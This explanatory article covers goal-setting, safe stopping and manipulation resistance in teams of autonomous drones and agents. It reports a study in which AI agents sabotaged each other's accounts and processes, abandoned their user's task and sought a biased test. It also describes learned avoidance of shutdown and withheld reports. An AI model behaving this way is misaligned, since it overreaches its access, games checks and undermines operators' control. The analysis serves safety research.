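# Goal alignment, safe interruption and resistance to manipulation in teams of autonomous robots and simulated military agents

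## What a team of autonomous agents is and why sound members do not make a sound team

A team of autonomous agents is a group of robots or computer programs that carry out one mission together, each choosing its own actions based on what it observes. Examples include search drones, warehouse robots, driverless military vehicles and the simulated forces in a war game. Research on these teams draws on robotics, machine learning and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Three problems remain unsolved: giving the agents a goal they pursue together, stopping one of them safely, and keeping the group sound when someone feeds it false information or takes over a member.

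In this example, eight drones search a four-by-two-kilometre stretch of countryside for one parked vehicle. One human operator launches them, watches their positions on a map and can stop any of them at any moment. The map has 128 square cells, each 250 metres across, grouped into eight sectors of 16, and each drone starts with its own sector.

Each drone is an *agent*. Every few seconds it reads its camera, position sensor and radio and picks one of five actions: fly north, south, east or west, or hover. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose. Engineers may have written that rule by hand, or a training program may have found it by trial and error in a simulator, adjusting the rule to increase a number called the *reward*. Suppose the reward is 100 points when the operator receives a confirmed position for the vehicle, and zero otherwise.

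The actions that the eight drones take at one moment make up the *joint action*. With five options for each drone, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible joint actions, and whether drone 3's move is good depends on what the other seven do. Flying east is fine unless drone 4 is flying west through the same cell at the same height. Drone 3 may lack this information because it has only its own camera picture and whatever messages reach it. It may also have no report that drone 7 lost its camera ten minutes ago. This is *partial observation*, in which each agent acts on incomplete information that differs from what the others have.

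### The search as a game

The standard mathematical description of such a situation is the *Markov game*. It has four ingredients:

- a set of states *s*. Here a state records where the drones are, how much battery each has left, which cells they have searched and where the vehicle is. The drones' positions alone allow 128⁸ combinations, about 7 × 10¹⁶;
- a set of actions for each agent, here the same five for all;
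- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a₈), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the present state is s and the drones take the joint action (a₁, …, a₈). The word "Markov" means that nothing further back than the present state matters to this probability;
- a reward Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a₈) for each agent *i*.

Partial observation adds a rule for what each agent perceives in each state. The policy of drone *i* is then πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), the probability that it takes action aᵢ after observing oᵢ, or after a whole history of observations if it has a memory. Training usually tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a find worth 100 points after 50 steps counts for about 60 at the start, so training favors faster searches.

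Notice that the definition gives every agent its own reward and its own policy. Nowhere does it mention a team. If all eight rewards are identical, the game is fully cooperative, and one might expect the rest to follow. It doesn't, and the concept that explains why is the *Nash equilibrium*: a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Write Vᵢ for the expected total reward of agent *i*, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the others. Then the policies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent *i* and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

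Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

Suppose two of the drones have signs of the vehicle in two places, a strong one in a distant wood and a weak one in a nearby field, and that confirming a sighting takes two cameras looking from two sides. Both drones get the same expected reward:

| | Drone 2 goes to the wood | Drone 2 goes to the field |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone 1 goes to the wood** | 10 | 0 |
| **Drone 1 goes to the field** | 0 | 4 |

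Both drones going to the wood is a Nash equilibrium. Both going to the field is also one, because a drone that switches to the wood alone lowers the score from 4 points to 0. Two drones with exactly the same goal can therefore be stuck at less than half of the available points, because neither can improve the score by switching alone.

Learning makes this problem harder to avoid. While drone 3 adjusts its policy, the other seven adjust theirs, so the same move in the same place earns a different reward later in training than it did earlier. Engineers commonly respond by training the agents together but letting them act separately (centralised training with decentralised execution). In the simulator, the training program uses the full state and the joint action to estimate how much reward each joint action will bring, then uses that estimate to correct all eight policies. In the field, each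 drone carries only its own policy and acts on its own observations.

The method works because the drones' habits come to fit one another, but this is also its weakness. Suppose one training run produces a pair of drones that always goes to the wood, and another produces a pair that always goes to the field. The first pair scores 10 points and the second scores 4, and both pass their tests. If the operator then loses a drone and replaces it with one from the other pair, the new pair scores 0, even though each drone still does exactly what it did when it passed its tests. Neither drone is defective, so inspecting each one separately would not reveal a fault.

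### Programmed, learned and language-driven teams

It matters where a team's policies come from. In a *programmed* team, people wrote the rules or the planning method. Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes a probable example that is similar to the eight-drone search. In the Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain, Australian, American and British soldiers programmed drones to fly to a location and divide up the sector among themselves, using what one operator called "pretty simple AI software". A programmed team can still adapt its plans. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the US military, had a team of robots head for a target location while avoiding detection by the opposing side. The robots started with little information about the terrain or the threats and kept revising their plans as more came in. Their planner used mixed-integer optimisation,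 a way of finding the best plan when some of the choices are all-or-nothing, such as which robot takes which route. An engineer can read a planner of this kind and say what it is optimising, but nobody can list in advance every situation it will meet.

A *learned* team gets its policies from training, and they are stored in the weights of neural networks. These policies can handle situations that no programmer listed, but nobody can read them from the weights the way one reads a program. Whatever happened during training has also shaped them, including things the engineers never meant to teach.

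The newest teams consist of *LLM agents*, which use a large language model to plan in words. The operator types a sentence, a model breaks it into tasks, and other models receive those tasks as text. This is convenient, but because orders, reports and remarks all arrive as text, an agent may act on a false report as if it were an order. Real machines mix the types of agent. A language model may decide where a drone should go while a conventional autopilot keeps it in the air.

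### What such teams did in 2026

The closest real counterpart to the example is a British test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory, announced in 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with it. Before that it had tried two industry systems, one from BlueBear, a Saab company, and one from a consortium led by Applied Intuition. A brigadier at Army Headquarters defined true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups". Dstl, judging its own project, calls the flights the UK's first demonstrations of collective control at high technology readiness. Its announcement gives no figures for missions flown, failures or the number of people needed to control the eight aircraft.

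A photograph in Janes, the defence publication, shows more than one Applied Intuition pilot standing by at an eight-vehicle test on 28 April 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) relays a Telegraph account of eight quadcopters in Wales, possibly from the same programme. In that account, two scouted ahead, the rest tracked a mock armoured column, and a human gave permission for a simulated strike. This division of labour is teamwork, but it falls well short of collective intelligence. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* suggests a more modest label for current technology, "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". Understood this way, the eight-drone search is an ordinary case for 2026.

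DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an exercise with four driverless vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October. Its blog post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, describes them as working "as a team". The vehicles came from RACER, an off-road autonomy programme that was already nearing its end in January, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). The fullest account, OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, relays an article by the US Army. A simulated warning from satellite images started the exercise, and an operator assigned the mission. The lead vehicle drove up a track, detected a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped to wait for orders, while two others moved forward to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away.

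At Fort Knox, the robots moved, detected and tracked targets autonomously but needed a human's approval to fire. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, told the Army that the operator has total control over what to do with the things the robots see. But the operator sees each detection as a cropped image that the vehicle selected. Working from these images, the operator can correct a bad decision about a target much more easily than a bad picture of it, and can do nothing about a target the vehicle missed.

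Scout AI, an American start-up, has made the boldest claims, which Jacobs reports from Wired in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. In a closed test in central California, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) took a typed command, planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. These smaller models then issued commands to the software that controls the machines. The drones found an unarmed truck, and one of them destroyed it, without a human intervening in real time. The chief executive says that older military systems, unlike this one, can only follow a script. The only evidence for these claims is the company's account of a single demonstration, and the company expects to need at least another year before the system is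 ready for use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who thinks the US has to pursue such technology, said in the same article that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably and securely.

The field is weakest at verification. These events show that a team can complete a mission under conditions its makers or sponsors chose. None of the published accounts reports what happens if someone swaps a member, stops one halfway through a mission, or lies to it.

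### Why testing the members is not enough

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of interacting AI agents of every kind bring risks distinct from those of a single agent, and that making each agent safe will not necessarily remove them. They sort the failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is failure to cooperate despite a common goal, as with the wood-and-field pair. *Conflict* is failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. *Collusion* is cooperation that people did not want. Their standard case is a market, but it would also occur if two drones that were supposed to check each other's sightings learned to confirm whatever the other reported.

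They give several reasons for the claim, and each applies to the drones. Obedient agents can still clash if they obey different people. If four drones obey a British operator and four obey an Australian one, their obedience does not settle which group gives way when both need the same strip of airspace. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can also add up in a network. Suppose each drone raises a false alarm in one hour out of a hundred, and any alarm draws the other seven away from their sectors. If the alarms are independent, the search breaks down in 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 per cent, of all hours, which is nearly eight times the rate of a single drone. Finally, a group may acquire abilities or goals that nobody could attribute to any one member.

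The agents' failures may also not be independent. If two drones each miss the vehicle one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if both run the same software, and it cannot recognise a vehicle under netting, the second drone will not help find one hidden that way. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the effects of networks of similar agents.

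They offer a taxonomy with examples and do not claim to have measured how common or serious these failures are; they call for new methods to find that out. They also leave aside almost entirely the benefits of multi-agent systems, among which they name greater robustness. That omission matters, because eight mediocre drones with different weaknesses may well find the vehicle more reliably than one excellent drone. But one counterexample is enough to show that sound members do not guarantee a sound team, and the table above supplies it. An assessor therefore cannot certify the search by certifying each of the eight drones separately.

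### The three problems in the eight-drone search

The operator wants the vehicle found quickly, without collisions and without drones hovering over people's gardens, but the reward of 100 points depends only on the find. If every drone receives the 100 points whoever makes the find, a drone that loiters at the edge of the map earns as much as the one that found the vehicle, which makes it harder to identify the behaviour that training should encourage. If only the finder receives them, a drone has a reason to keep a promising sighting to itself. The *goal problem* is to choose rewards, rules or instructions so that the drones, each pursuing its own goal, together do what the operator intended.

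If the operator stops drone 3 because it has strayed towards a village, cutting its motors could drop it onto a house. "Stop" therefore has to mean entering a safe state, such as hovering or landing, and the other seven drones have to keep clear. A stopped drone earns no reward because it finds nothing, so during training it can learn to avoid the places or behaviour that led to stops, whether or not the operator intended that lesson. Some training methods are designed to keep interruptions from affecting what the drones learn. If the drones share a reward, stopping drone 3 also reduces drone 4's reward, and drone 4 may learn to withhold the report that would have led the operator to stop drone 3. The *stopping problem* therefore concerns all eight drones, even if the operator only ever stops one.

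An adversary can manipulate the team in three ways. He can alter what a drone perceives, for instance with a decoy vehicle, send it a forged message that sector 5 is clear, or capture a drone and make it send false reports to the others, perhaps different ones to drone 1 and drone 2. In the *manipulation problem*, the seven honest drones may all follow their policies flawlessly and still leave the vehicle where it stands because they relied on a report they could not check.

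These problems cannot be solved one at a time. Suppose the engineers guard against the adversary by programming the drones to take over the sector of any neighbour that falls silent. The operator stops drone 3 to keep it away from the village. Drone 3 lands at once, but drone 4 detects a gap in the search pattern and flies to the village to fill it. Every drone has behaved as designed, yet the team lacks group corrigibility, which means that the group as a whole does not accept a stop even though each drone does. The engineers cannot simply have every drone withdraw whenever one goes silent, because an adversary with a radio jammer could then end the entire search.

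## Stating a goal that the agents will pursue together

The operator of the eight-drone search can state the goal in a sentence: find the vehicle quickly, without colliding or hovering over people's gardens. But a training program needs a number for each drone at each step. Most of the difficulty lies in turning the sentence into those numbers, and it arises even with two drones.

### Three rewards for two drones

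Suppose drone A photographs six cells and drone B photographs five, with three cells in common. Together they have covered 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 cells.

An *individual reward* gives each drone one point for every cell it photographed, so A gets 6 and B gets 5. The total is 11 points for 8 cells because the three overlapping cells are counted twice. A *shared reward* gives both drones the team's total, 8. A *difference reward* gives each drone the team's total minus what the total would have been without that drone. Without A, the team would have covered B's five cells, so A gets 8 − 5 = 3. Without B, it would have covered A's six, so B gets 8 − 6 = 2.

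Now offer B another route, which covers only four cells but none of A's:

| | B on the old route | B on the new route |
|---|---|---|
| **Cells the team covers** | 8 | 10 |
| **B's individual reward** | 5 | 4 |
| **B's shared reward** | 8 | 10 |
| **B's difference reward** | 2 | 4 |

With an individual reward, B learns to keep the worse route. With either of the others it learns to switch, and the gain to B equals the gain to the team. This always holds. Write G(a) for the team's score when the drones take the joint action a, and G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ) for the score if drone *i* had done some fixed default thing cᵢ instead, such as staying on the ground. The difference reward is

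Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

Nothing drone *i* does affects the second term, so any change in its behaviour moves Dᵢ and G by the same amount.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system *factored* if an agent that raises its own reward can never lower the team's score. They warn against a weaker condition that sounds just as good, that the team must gain whenever all its members gain together. Rewards that add up to the team's score meet this weaker condition, as when A and B split the overlapping cells evenly and get 4.5 and 3.5. Yet if B's other route covered only three fresh cells, B would stay where it was, because switching would raise the team's score from 8 to 9 but lower B's own reward from 3.5 to 3.

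In their experiment, each of 168 agents picks one night a week to visit a bar. A night is most valuable with six visitors and close to worthless when the bar is crowded. All the agents used the same learning rule, and only the reward varied. When visitors split each night's value equally, the results got worse over time. When all seven nights counted equally, a shared reward reached the best possible outcome only after 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as difference rewards took. With a shared reward, each agent has to detect the effect of its own choice among the effects of 167 others. The subtraction used in difference rewards removes most of that noise.

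In a typical run with difference rewards, six agents came on each of six nights, and the other 132 crowded into the seventh. This produces an excellent total score because only one night is overcrowded, but it would have dismayed an engineer who also wanted the agents spread evenly. Difference rewards make agents better at pursuing the score they are given, but they don't correct a score that leaves out something the engineer wants.

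### Finding out who contributed

The *credit assignment* problem is working out how much credit each member deserves for the team's result. If training gets this wrong, some members may stop contributing and rely on the others, which is called *free-riding*.

Free-riding needs no bad intent. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the example of two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. One happens to become the better shot. Whenever the other shoots, the team does worse on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. They call this the "lazy agent" problem. Their remedy is to train a network that estimates the team's future reward as a sum of parts, one for each agent:

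Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_d(h_d, a_d),

where hᵢ is what agent *i* has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. Each agent then simply picks the action with the highest value in its own part. In two-player maze tasks this beat both independent learners and a single central controller. But some tasks do not split into sums. In the wood-and-field search, the drones score 10 together in the wood, 4 together in the field and 0 apart. A sum would need 10 + 4 to equal 0 + 0.

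Difference rewards avoid that restriction, but Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that someone must either know the formula for the team's score or have a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Someone must also choose the default action. One way to avoid that choice is to compare the agent's action with the average of what its own policy might have done. Castellini and colleagues prove that this comparison reduces the noise in learning without changing its average direction, and that, under technical conditions, the team's policy converges to a local optimum. No small adjustment improves such a policy, but a much better one may exist.

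Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tests how much the choice of reward matters. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a simulated fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The simulator can replay any step with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting, and comparing the two outcomes gives that agent's exact difference reward for the step. Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each kind of reward and tested every team on the same thirty new fires. The score was how long the cells burned, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. Teams trained with shared rewards scored 26.6 per cent. Those trained with a local reward, which paid agents for treating cells at or beside the fire whether or not this saved anything, scored 24.7. Teams trained with difference rewards scored 20.9 and beat both in all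 eight matched comparisons.

Many projects have no simulator they can rewind. A common substitute is to train a second network, the *critic*, to predict how the team would have done had an agent acted otherwise. In the wildfire test this learned credit gave 27.0 per cent, no better than the shared reward. Half of the teams trained this way got stuck on policies that no longer changed, but removing the cause did not help. The four critics that Moghaddasi examined accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in the team's results, yet the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large, and they ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for a hand crew, a bulldozer and an aircraft. A critic's accuracy in predicting mission scores is therefore very little evidence that it credits the right drone.

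The wildfire results help to settle an apparent dispute about whether credit assignment beats a shared team reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026), on training teams of language models with one collective reward, points out that agents that share a network and receive only a team reward match credit-assignment methods on benchmarks based on the video game StarCraft. But the leading methods in that literature learn their estimates of credit, and in the wildfire task, exact credit beat the shared reward while learned credit did not. Engineers who have a simulator they can rewind should probably use difference rewards, and those who don't may lose little by starting with the shared reward. However, the evidence for exact credit comes from one simulated task, and the one-step version of exact credit gives a firebreak no credit for the spread it blocks later.

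Free-riding also occurs among language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it as a recurring failure, along with a coordinating agent that starts useless helpers to collect a bonus for parallel work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same remedy as for the drones, removing one agent while holding the others fixed and comparing the results. This takes a few extra evaluations per task, whereas Shapley values, an older way of dividing credit, consider every possible subset of the team, which means 256 subsets for eight agents.

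Rewarding agents according to their contribution can backfire when they can influence how it is measured. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson expects such rewards to encourage agents to claim credit falsely and to work in obscure ways so that others cannot steal their work. An agent that writes its own progress report for a language model to grade might persuade the model to give it a better score, which Drone 3 cannot do with a simulator.

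Difference rewards can also miss an agent's contribution when a task needs several agents at once. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a test in which a point of interest counts only if enough rovers observe it together. If three rovers are needed and only two have arrived, removing either one doesn't change the score, so neither gets a reward. Moghaddasi describes one remedy, D++, which adds imaginary copies of the agent and measures how the score would change. The wood-and-field pair has a similar problem. When both drones are in the field, each has a difference reward of 4, and a drone that leaves for the wood alone gets 0, so even perfect credit assignment leaves them in the field.

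### When robots from two makers meet

Two warehouse robots from different makers meet head-on in an aisle. They share the goal of getting past each other. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and score 1 each. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they block each other and score 0.

Like the wood and the field, both conventions are Nash equilibria, but the two conventions are equally good, so the shared goal favours neither. If each maker's training settles on one by chance, half of all pairs of makers will be incompatible. The robots lack the skill of working with a partner they have never met, which is called *zero-shot coordination* or *ad hoc teamwork*.

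In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute failures with new partners partly to such conventions and partly to free-riding. They give each agent a shared reward minus a private cost for its own effort. Suppose one drone is enough to watch a ridge, watching it is worth 10 points to each of two drones, and flying there costs 3. If one drone flies and the other stays put, the first ends up with 7 points and the second with 10, and neither can do better by changing its choice alone. The degree of free-riding is the difference between their costs, here 3. The arrangement fails when two drones that both learned to stay put are paired, because neither watches the ridge.

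The easiest remedy is a published rule, such as "keep left". Nothing can replace such a rule when the options are perfectly symmetrical, because robots trained separately would choose the same side only by luck. But makers cannot write rules for every situation, so researchers also try to train robots that can work with unfamiliar partners.

The largest family of methods trains an agent with a varied population of partners. Qu and colleagues object that producing a good population usually takes task-specific guesswork, requires too many resources for large models, and doesn't strongly guarantee that the agent will succeed with partners outside the population. Forkel and Foerster (2025) use a less resource-intensive method that adds randomness to the policies during training. It scales well, but it did not stop free-riding in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

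Their own method makes each agent cautious about its partner. The agent stops maximizing its expected score and maximizes

min over p of [ E_p(u) + (1/τ) · KL(p, x) ].

Here u is the agent's score, x is how the partner behaved in training, and p is a worse way it might behave. KL(p, x) measures how far p departs from x, and τ sets how cautious the agent is. With a larger τ, the agent takes larger departures into account.

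The warehouse robot could also have a third option, creeping past at walking pace, which scores 0.6 whatever the other robot does. Its training partner kept left 95 per cent of the time, so keeping left has an expected score of 0.95. With τ = 1, the cautious value of keeping left is 0.92, and the robot still keeps left. With τ = 10, the value falls to 0.30, and the robot creeps. Creeping scores an average of 0.35 points less per meeting with its old partner, but 0.6 points more with a stranger who keeps right. This protection depends on the 5 per cent of meetings in which the partner did not keep left. If the partner had always kept left, the method would treat any departure as impossible, and the robot would learn no caution. The full method therefore also rewards some randomness in every policy.

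Caution can even help a team do its task. Qu and colleagues consider two robots that push a load towards a target one metre away, where effort adds to each robot's loss. At the ordinary equilibrium, each contributes a third of the push needed, so the load stops 33 centimetres short. A moderately cautious robot pushes harder in case its partner does too little. In their formula, with the randomness setting at 1 and the caution setting τ at 0.5, each contributes 0.4 of the push needed and the load stops 20 centimetres short. Each robot's loss falls from 0.111 to 0.100, leaving out a constant loss from random variation. At τ = 1 the load reaches the target, but the extra effort raises the loss to 0.125.

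They also prove that two-player symmetric games of this kind have no equilibrium with free-riding above a degree δ once τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game. The reasoning is that a free-rider has the most to lose if its partner stops working. Under this bound, halving the tolerated degree of free-riding can require four times the caution.

In their experiments, the method coordinated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than the standard one, in which each agent learns independently and which repeatedly led to free-riding. A small preliminary trial with language models suggested the same advantage. They acknowledge that caution lowers performance in some games. The free-riding theorem covers only two players, so it is a good reason to try the method with eight drones but not a guarantee that it will work.

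### Penalties and prohibitions

The operator's sentence also contained limits: no collisions and nothing over the gardens. The easy way to include them is to subtract points when the robots break them. *MAexp* (2024), a platform for training exploring robots, rewards finishing and covering new ground, and penalises overlap, collisions and time taken. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Real-Time Multi-Robot Cooperative Exploration* (2023) penalises overlap only until the robots have explored 90 per cent of the map.

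A penalty lets a drone do something undesirable whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. This is suitable for overlap, because a little overlap does no harm, but less suitable for flying over the village. Suppose a find earns 100 points, and a short cut across the rooftops raises the chance of finding the vehicle by five percentage points, which is worth 5 points on average. The drone takes the short cut if the penalty is 3 and goes round if it is 20, but even a penalty of 20 won't stop it when the short cut is worth 25. If the penalty is 10,000, a drone with a 2 per cent risk of straying over the village loses an average of 200 points per flight, twice what a find is worth, so it learns to stay on the ground.

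A *constraint* sets a limit that the agents may not exceed in exchange for more reward. One version limits an average. The agents maximize the expected reward, provided that the expected number of incursions per mission is at most 0.01. This limits the average over many missions but not the number in any single mission, so ten incursions in one mission and none in the other 999 would satisfy it.

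A *hard constraint* removes every action that would break the limit from the policy's options, so the drone never weighs flying over the village against making a find. The guarantee is much stronger, but it holds only if the drone knows its position, has a correct map and correctly predicts where each action will take it. At least one permitted action must also remain. If the wind has blown the drone over the village, even hovering breaks the limit, so the engineers must give it a separate instruction for leaving.

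Hard constraints have greater drawbacks for a team than for a single agent, because whether one agent's move is safe depends on what the others do. Suppose each drone's estimate of its position can be wrong by one cell. The engineers can prevent collisions between drones in different sectors without any radio contact by forbidding every cell that borders another drone's sector. On the 16-by-8 map, divided into four-by-four sectors, this rules out 68 of the 128 cells. If the drones reserve cells by radio instead, they can use the whole map, but the guarantee against collisions then depends on messages that an adversary can jam or forge.

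It makes sense to keep hard constraints for the few things that must never happen and that a drone can measure. A drone can check its distance from a mapped village more easily than it can check whether it is bothering someone in a garden.

### What a cyber-defence agent gave up

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off in adding an objective that the reward omits. The study used CybORG, a simulator in which a learning agent defends a network against a scripted attacker moving through it. There is only one defender, so the study compares ways of steering an agent without the complications of a team.

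The basic network has 16 computers, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The defender loses points for compromised machines, 10 points each time the attacker disrupts a machine, and 1 point for restoring a machine, since that interrupts service. The best possible score is zero. Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately left the login server, the database and the web front end out of this reward. These servers matter for *confidentiality* (outsiders cannot read the data), *integrity* (they cannot alter it) and *availability* (legitimate users can reach the services).

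An agent trained on the reward alone scored −588, far better than the −3,199 of a defender that only watched. But it protected the three servers no better than that defender, as both had a "resilience drop" of 0.61. The resilience drop is a weighted measure of damage to the three qualities.

The researchers then tried to make the agent protect one quality at a time. They either added a bonus during training or left the trained policy alone and mixed it with a second policy that favours protective actions:

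π = (1 − α) π_reward + α π_protect.

A fixed α applies the same mixture throughout. The adaptive version sets α to 1 while the agent sees that an attack has affected a relevant server, and to 0 otherwise. Against an attacker that targets the three servers, the rewards were as follows, with the resilience drop in brackets:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward only** | −588 (0.61) | −588 (0.61) | −588 (0.61) |
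| **Largest training bonus** | −723 (0.27) | −653 (0.55) | −1,146 (0.01) |
| **Fixed, α = 0.5** | −991 (0.29) | −978 (0.53) | −1,947 (0.15) |
| **Fixed, α = 1** | −3,648 (0.27) | −3,576 (0.51) | −5,492 (0.09) |
| **Adaptive** | −970 (0.28) | −903 (0.54) | −1,842 (0.08) |

The adaptive agent gave up 382 points of reward for confidentiality, 316 for integrity and 1,254 for availability. The drop for integrity hardly changes, partly because confidentiality makes up 60 per cent of the measure. With α = 1, the agent chose a protective action at every step and still suffered damage, while its reward fell below the watcher's. An agent can follow a rule about actions perfectly and still not produce the outcome that people wanted from the rule.

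In the table, the adaptive rule scores only slightly better than an even mixture. Its advantage appears when the attacker ignores the three servers. In that case, the agent set to protect confidentiality scored −731, against −729 for the reward-only agent and −2,964 for α = 1. Protection that starts only on evidence of an attack barely lowers the score when the servers are not under attack, but it starts a step late, after the attacker has reached a server.

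The training bonus looks like the best trade-off on the small network, but its advantage did not last on a larger one. On a network of 46 computers, the share of steps at which the bonus-trained agent acted to protect availability fell from 0.89 to 0.06, while the adaptive agent's share stayed near 0.5. But the adaptive agent's reward there was −11,206, worse than the −8,343 for only watching. Mujtaba and colleagues call the adaptive approach balanced and practical, which is fair for confidentiality and integrity but hard to defend for availability on the larger network. A trade-off tuned on four drones may therefore need to be measured again on eight.

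### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the examples so far, one designer set all the goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when nobody had reconciled the agents' goals. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same Python program into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Each run had a four-hour limit, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

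Anthropic consistently saw the agents fight what it calls a "turf war", whichever model it tested. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

How the conflicts ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though some of these truces came only after one agent had won by force and then backed down. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. A truce also did not mean that the agents carried out their orders. In several Mythos 5 episodes they held a contest for the fastest program, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. The agent working in the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral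 but favour Rust. In many other successful episodes the agents cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to intervene, which is closer to what an operator would want.

These results do not show how often robots would come into conflict. The agents worked on software and had enough access to shut one another out, which a robot may be unable to do to its neighbour. They had hours to reconsider and could undo much of the damage, whereas two drones converging on the same airspace have seconds and cannot undo a collision. The agents' orders were deliberately incompatible, and all three agents ran on the same model. The experiment also does not predict how language models would behave as opposing commanders in a wargame, where conflict is part of the task.

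It does show that agents can wreck the common work while each pursues a legitimate order, and that more capable models do not reliably avoid this. Anderson suspects that with more aggressive training, small mistakes in the orders will cause such conflicts even in teams meant to cooperate. Agents that defer too readily may instead drop their own task for one the group has adopted. A British and an Australian operator who share the eight drones need to agree before take-off whose drones give way, and whom the drones should ask in cases the agreement does not cover.

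## Designing a stop command for one robot among many

The operator will sometimes have to stop a drone, however carefully the engineers state the goal. For example, drone 3 might be 60 metres up and flying at 15 m/s towards the village when the operator stops it. Before take-off, the designers must decide where a stopped drone should end up, who may stop it, which other drones stop with it, who needs to know, and who searches its remaining cells. Keeping a learning drone from avoiding stops is a separate problem that depends on its training.

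### What a stopped drone should do

The simplest stop cuts the power, and for a robot arm in a factory this often works, because the arm stands on a fixed base and its joints brake when the power goes. Factory engineers sort stops into three categories. These have their own clause in EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Estonian edition of the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of robot arms, explains them as follows:

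- Category 0 removes the power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.
- Category 1 brakes under control, which keeps the arm on its path, and removes the power once the arm stands still.
- Category 2 brakes under control and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop would make drone 3 fall for about 3.5 seconds. Ignoring air resistance, it would travel another 52 metres forward and hit the ground at about 37 m/s, possibly in the village that the operator wanted to protect. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires a stop to end hazardous movements "without creating additional hazards". Cutting all the power can fail this test even in a factory. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place and may have to stay on during the stop.

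For a drone, hovering corresponds to category 2. Landing and then switching off the motors corresponds to category 1, with an unusually long controlled phase. Hovering is quick and easy to reverse, but it drains the battery, so it is only a temporary safe state. Landing is a lasting one, but it takes 20 seconds from 60 metres at 3 m/s and needs clear ground. A sensible design might hover for up to 30 seconds and then land at a spot the engineers have surveyed, unless the operator decides otherwise. Landing and switching off the motors also fits factory practice, in which an emergency stop normally ends with the power off. An ABB robot manual, ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, lists category 0 or 1 for the emergency-stop input, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade-press article, puts emergency stops in category 1.

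No robot standard mentioned here applies directly to drone 3. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the latest standard for industrial robots, excludes airborne and military robots. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* is still a working draft and covers only robots that travel on the ground. The designers can use the stop categories, but citing them doesn't show that a drone is safe.

### Who may order a stop, and which drones it covers

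ISO requires that a person be able to trigger an emergency stop with a single action, without first having to think through the consequences. An operator who sees drone 3 heading for the village has no time to work out which drones are flying behind it, so the designers have to account for those drones beforehand.

Stopping and restarting need different rules. An emergency stop must override all other functions and last until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine by itself. For starting, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a *single point of control*, meaning that when one source of control starts a robot's motion, no other source can start or override that motion. If a British and an Australian operator share the eight drones, either could be allowed to stop any drone, but only the operator responsible for a drone could restart it. Restarting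 is more restricted because a mistaken restart could injure someone who is picking the drone up, while a mistaken stop delays the search.

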